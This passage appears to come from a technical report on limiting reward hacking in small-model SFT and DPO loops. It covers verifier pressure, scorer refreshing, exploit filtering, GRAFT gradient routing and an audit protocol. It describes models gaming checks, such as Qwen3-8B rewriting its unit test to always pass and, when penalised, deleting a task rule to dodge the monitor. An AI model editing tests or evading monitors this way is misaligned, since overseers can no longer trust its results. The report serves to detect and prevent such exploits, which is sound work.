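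A rising average can also hide losses on individual problems. In the same study, SFT on answers that matched an answer key raised accuracy by 5.6 points on a set of borderline problems. But 106 of the 1,163 problems went from being solved in most attempts to unsolved, compared with about 8 in a control without training. Results also varied between training seeds. When a majority vote among the model's own answers replaced the key, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs. A developer who can do only one run should be cautious about small gains.

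### Limiting the pressure on the verifier

Running fewer rounds and sampling fewer answers per prompt make a loop less likely to exploit the verifier's errors. With a numerical scorer, three rounds of learning to imitate the best of four answers are equivalent to taking the best of 64, which gives a KL divergence of 3.2. Three rounds with 16 answers give 7.3. With a pass/fail verifier, sampling fewer answers mainly keeps out hard prompts whose passes are unreliable, as PACE argues. Both limits work for SFT and DPO, but they also leave the model with fewer solutions to hard problems.

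A larger β restrains only DPO, and Ye and colleagues found that it can also keep a model from unlearning existing mistakes. An SFT loop can instead use a lower learning rate or fewer passes through the data. Adding an SFT term to DPO keeps the chosen answers likely, but it doesn't help when the chosen answer is itself an exploit.

Early stopping suits both methods, provided the decision to stop is based on the second evaluator and not on the training loss. Performance under DPO can peak early in the first pass over the data, so a developer should save and test several checkpoints within each round.

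### Refreshing the evaluator

Stopping early preserves a model but doesn't improve it further. If the verifier is a trained scorer or a judge, the developer can instead update the verifier using the model's latest answers and resume training.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied over-optimisation across four rounds of PPO training with a 410-million-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter scorer stood in for human judgement, and each round supplied new preferences for training a smaller scorer. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Training the smaller scorer on the preferences from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original SFT weights each round was the most robust choice,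 because models that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to make such updates cheaper. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A copy of each model served as its scorer, and a stronger Claude model took the place of a human expert. In the version that updates the scorer through its prompt, the process works as follows:

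1. Train against the scorer for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert grade 100 new answers.
3. If the expert's score has not fallen significantly, continue training.
4. If it has, stop, collect written feedback on new answers, and use it to rewrite the scorer's rubric.

In the other version, the researchers fine-tuned the scorer on new feedback every few hundred steps. The table compares each method's gain with the gain from having the expert grade every training answer.

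| Training | Qwen3-8B, share of full gain | Claude Haiku 4.5, share of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original scorer, stopped at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| Scorer updated with new rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Scorer fine-tuned on feedback | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

With Haiku, rewriting the rubric added nothing to what early stopping had already achieved. Fine-tuning worked well in both cases, but even the least demanding version for Qwen needed 3,000 expert grades at the start and 1,500 more per update. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 would take a person 500 hours. The expert's written comments were important, because a scorer trained only on the expert's numerical grades became over-optimised within 200 steps of every update.

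The 100-answer check is more practical, at about 17 hours by the same estimate. Ye and Benton consider it worthwhile because they found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, though they used GRPO and only one or two seeds per method. SFT and DPO loops pause naturally between rounds, so the developer can make such an update then and should re-score any stored answers afterwards.

### Removing or confining detected exploits

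A developer who can recognise some exploits can delete them before training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* describes how to do this for SFT. For each passing answer, a program calculates the weight change that training on it would cause, compresses that change into a short vector, and sorts the vectors into two groups. A person reads 16 answers from each group to decide which contains the exploits, and the program discards answers that resemble that group.

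In the study, strong language models read the answers, and the small model was Qwen2.5-3B. SFT on the filtered answers raised its true accuracy on maths from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% after SFT on randomly chosen answers that had passed the verifier. On code, where SFT on random passes had made the model worse, filtering brought a gain of 3.7 points. Detection worked less well once exploits made up more than 90% of the passes, which is a reason to apply the filter early. The filter could also clean the chosen answers in DPO pairs, but the study didn't test this.

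Deleting or penalising detected exploits can lead the model towards exploits the detector misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, showed this with Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task in which a model can edit its own test. Their monitor detected only one exploit, replacing the test with one that always passes. When they penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using that exploit but learned to remove the rule against reusing numbers, which it did in about 26% of attempts. Discarding flagged answers had a similar effect in six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model.

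An alternative, GRAFT, adds two small sets of parameters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to discard. Answers that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets, while flagged answers update only the set to be discarded, at double strength. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding detection. During training, the method also trains the first set by itself, preferably on tasks that offer no exploits, so that the model still works without the second set. After training, the developer deletes the second set and, ideally, the exploit with it.

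With GRAFT, Qwen3-8B used the detected exploit in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion, and almost never exploited the task afterwards. Its solve rate on a version of the task that can't be exploited was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The undetected exploits never became common during training, probably because the model was already earning full reward with the detected one. GRAFT may work less well when the undetected exploits are easier to find than the detected ones.

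Ward and colleagues also tried an SFT version on Qwen3-32B, which is larger than the models considered here. Half of the training examples were exploits, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat, the trained model never did on 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. With ordinary prompts, most methods had low cheating rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage. DPO's loss is a sum of per-pair terms, so a developer could route pairs whose chosen answer was flagged in the same way, but this is untested.

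The reinforcement learning experiments used simple rule-based monitors. GRAFT sometimes learned the intended task less well than other methods, perhaps because useful skills ended up in the deleted parameters. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that needs no labelled exploits, but that version suppressed only about 63% of the exploitation. For most small loops, correcting the verifier is easier than adding removable parameters. GRAFT is more promising where the developer knows the monitor misses some exploits but can't correct the monitor.

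### A protocol for one small-model loop

Suppose a developer wants a 4-billion-parameter model to write short Python functions, and has 5,000 problems with unit tests. Nobody has tested the following protocol as a whole, but each part follows from the results above or from ordinary sampling statistics.

1. **Split the problems.** Use 4,000 for training, 500 for choosing between rounds and 500 for the final report. Have someone write stricter tests for the last 1,000 without seeing the originals, and check these tests on programs known to be correct.
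2. **Measure the noise.** Score the untrained model twice on the 500 selection problems, with eight answers to each. The difference between the two scores gives a rough idea of how much a score can change without training.
3. **Sample and score.** Draw eight programs for each training problem and run the original tests. Include 20 canaries whose tests contradict their instructions, and never train on them.
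4. **Audit before training.** In the first round, read 250 randomly chosen passing programs. In later rounds, read 100, starting with problems that no program passed in the previous round. If the first audit finds any exploit, or a canary passes in any round, correct the fault and re-score the stored programs before continuing.
5. **Retrain.** Starting from the original weights, run SFT on up to four distinct passing programs per problem from all rounds so far.
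6. **Evaluate.** Run both the original and the stricter tests on the 500 selection problems. Record the average answer length too. A growing gap between the two pass rates is a warning of exploitation.
7. **Apply the stopping rule.** Stop after the first round that fails to raise the score on the stricter tests, after any later audit that finds more than five exploits in 100 programs, or after four rounds. Keep the checkpoint with the highest score on the stricter tests.
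8. **Report once.** Score the original model and the chosen one on the 500 unused problems, and read 100 of the chosen model's passing programs.

The first audit is large because rare exploits can matter later, as they did in the Countdown-Code experiments. At the 1.2% exploit rate in that SFT data, a sample of 250 programs has a 95% chance of including at least one exploit, compared with 70% for a sample of 100. In later rounds, the limit of five exploits in 100 programs would stop the loop 94% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and less than 2% of the time if it were 2%.

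The stopping rule will sometimes end a loop too early because of an unlucky score. Stopping early may lower accuracy by a point or two, but this is usually better than continuing into over-optimisation that is hard to undo. Over four rounds, the developer would read 650 programs, which takes about 33 hours at three minutes each. In the final report, the standard error of the gain is about 1.4 points if the two models' results differ on 10% of problems, so a measured gain of less than 3 points could be due to chance.

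For a DPO loop, the developer should also check 50 rejected programs per round for any that are correct. The developer would train on preference pairs with an added SFT term and test several checkpoints within each round on the selection problems.
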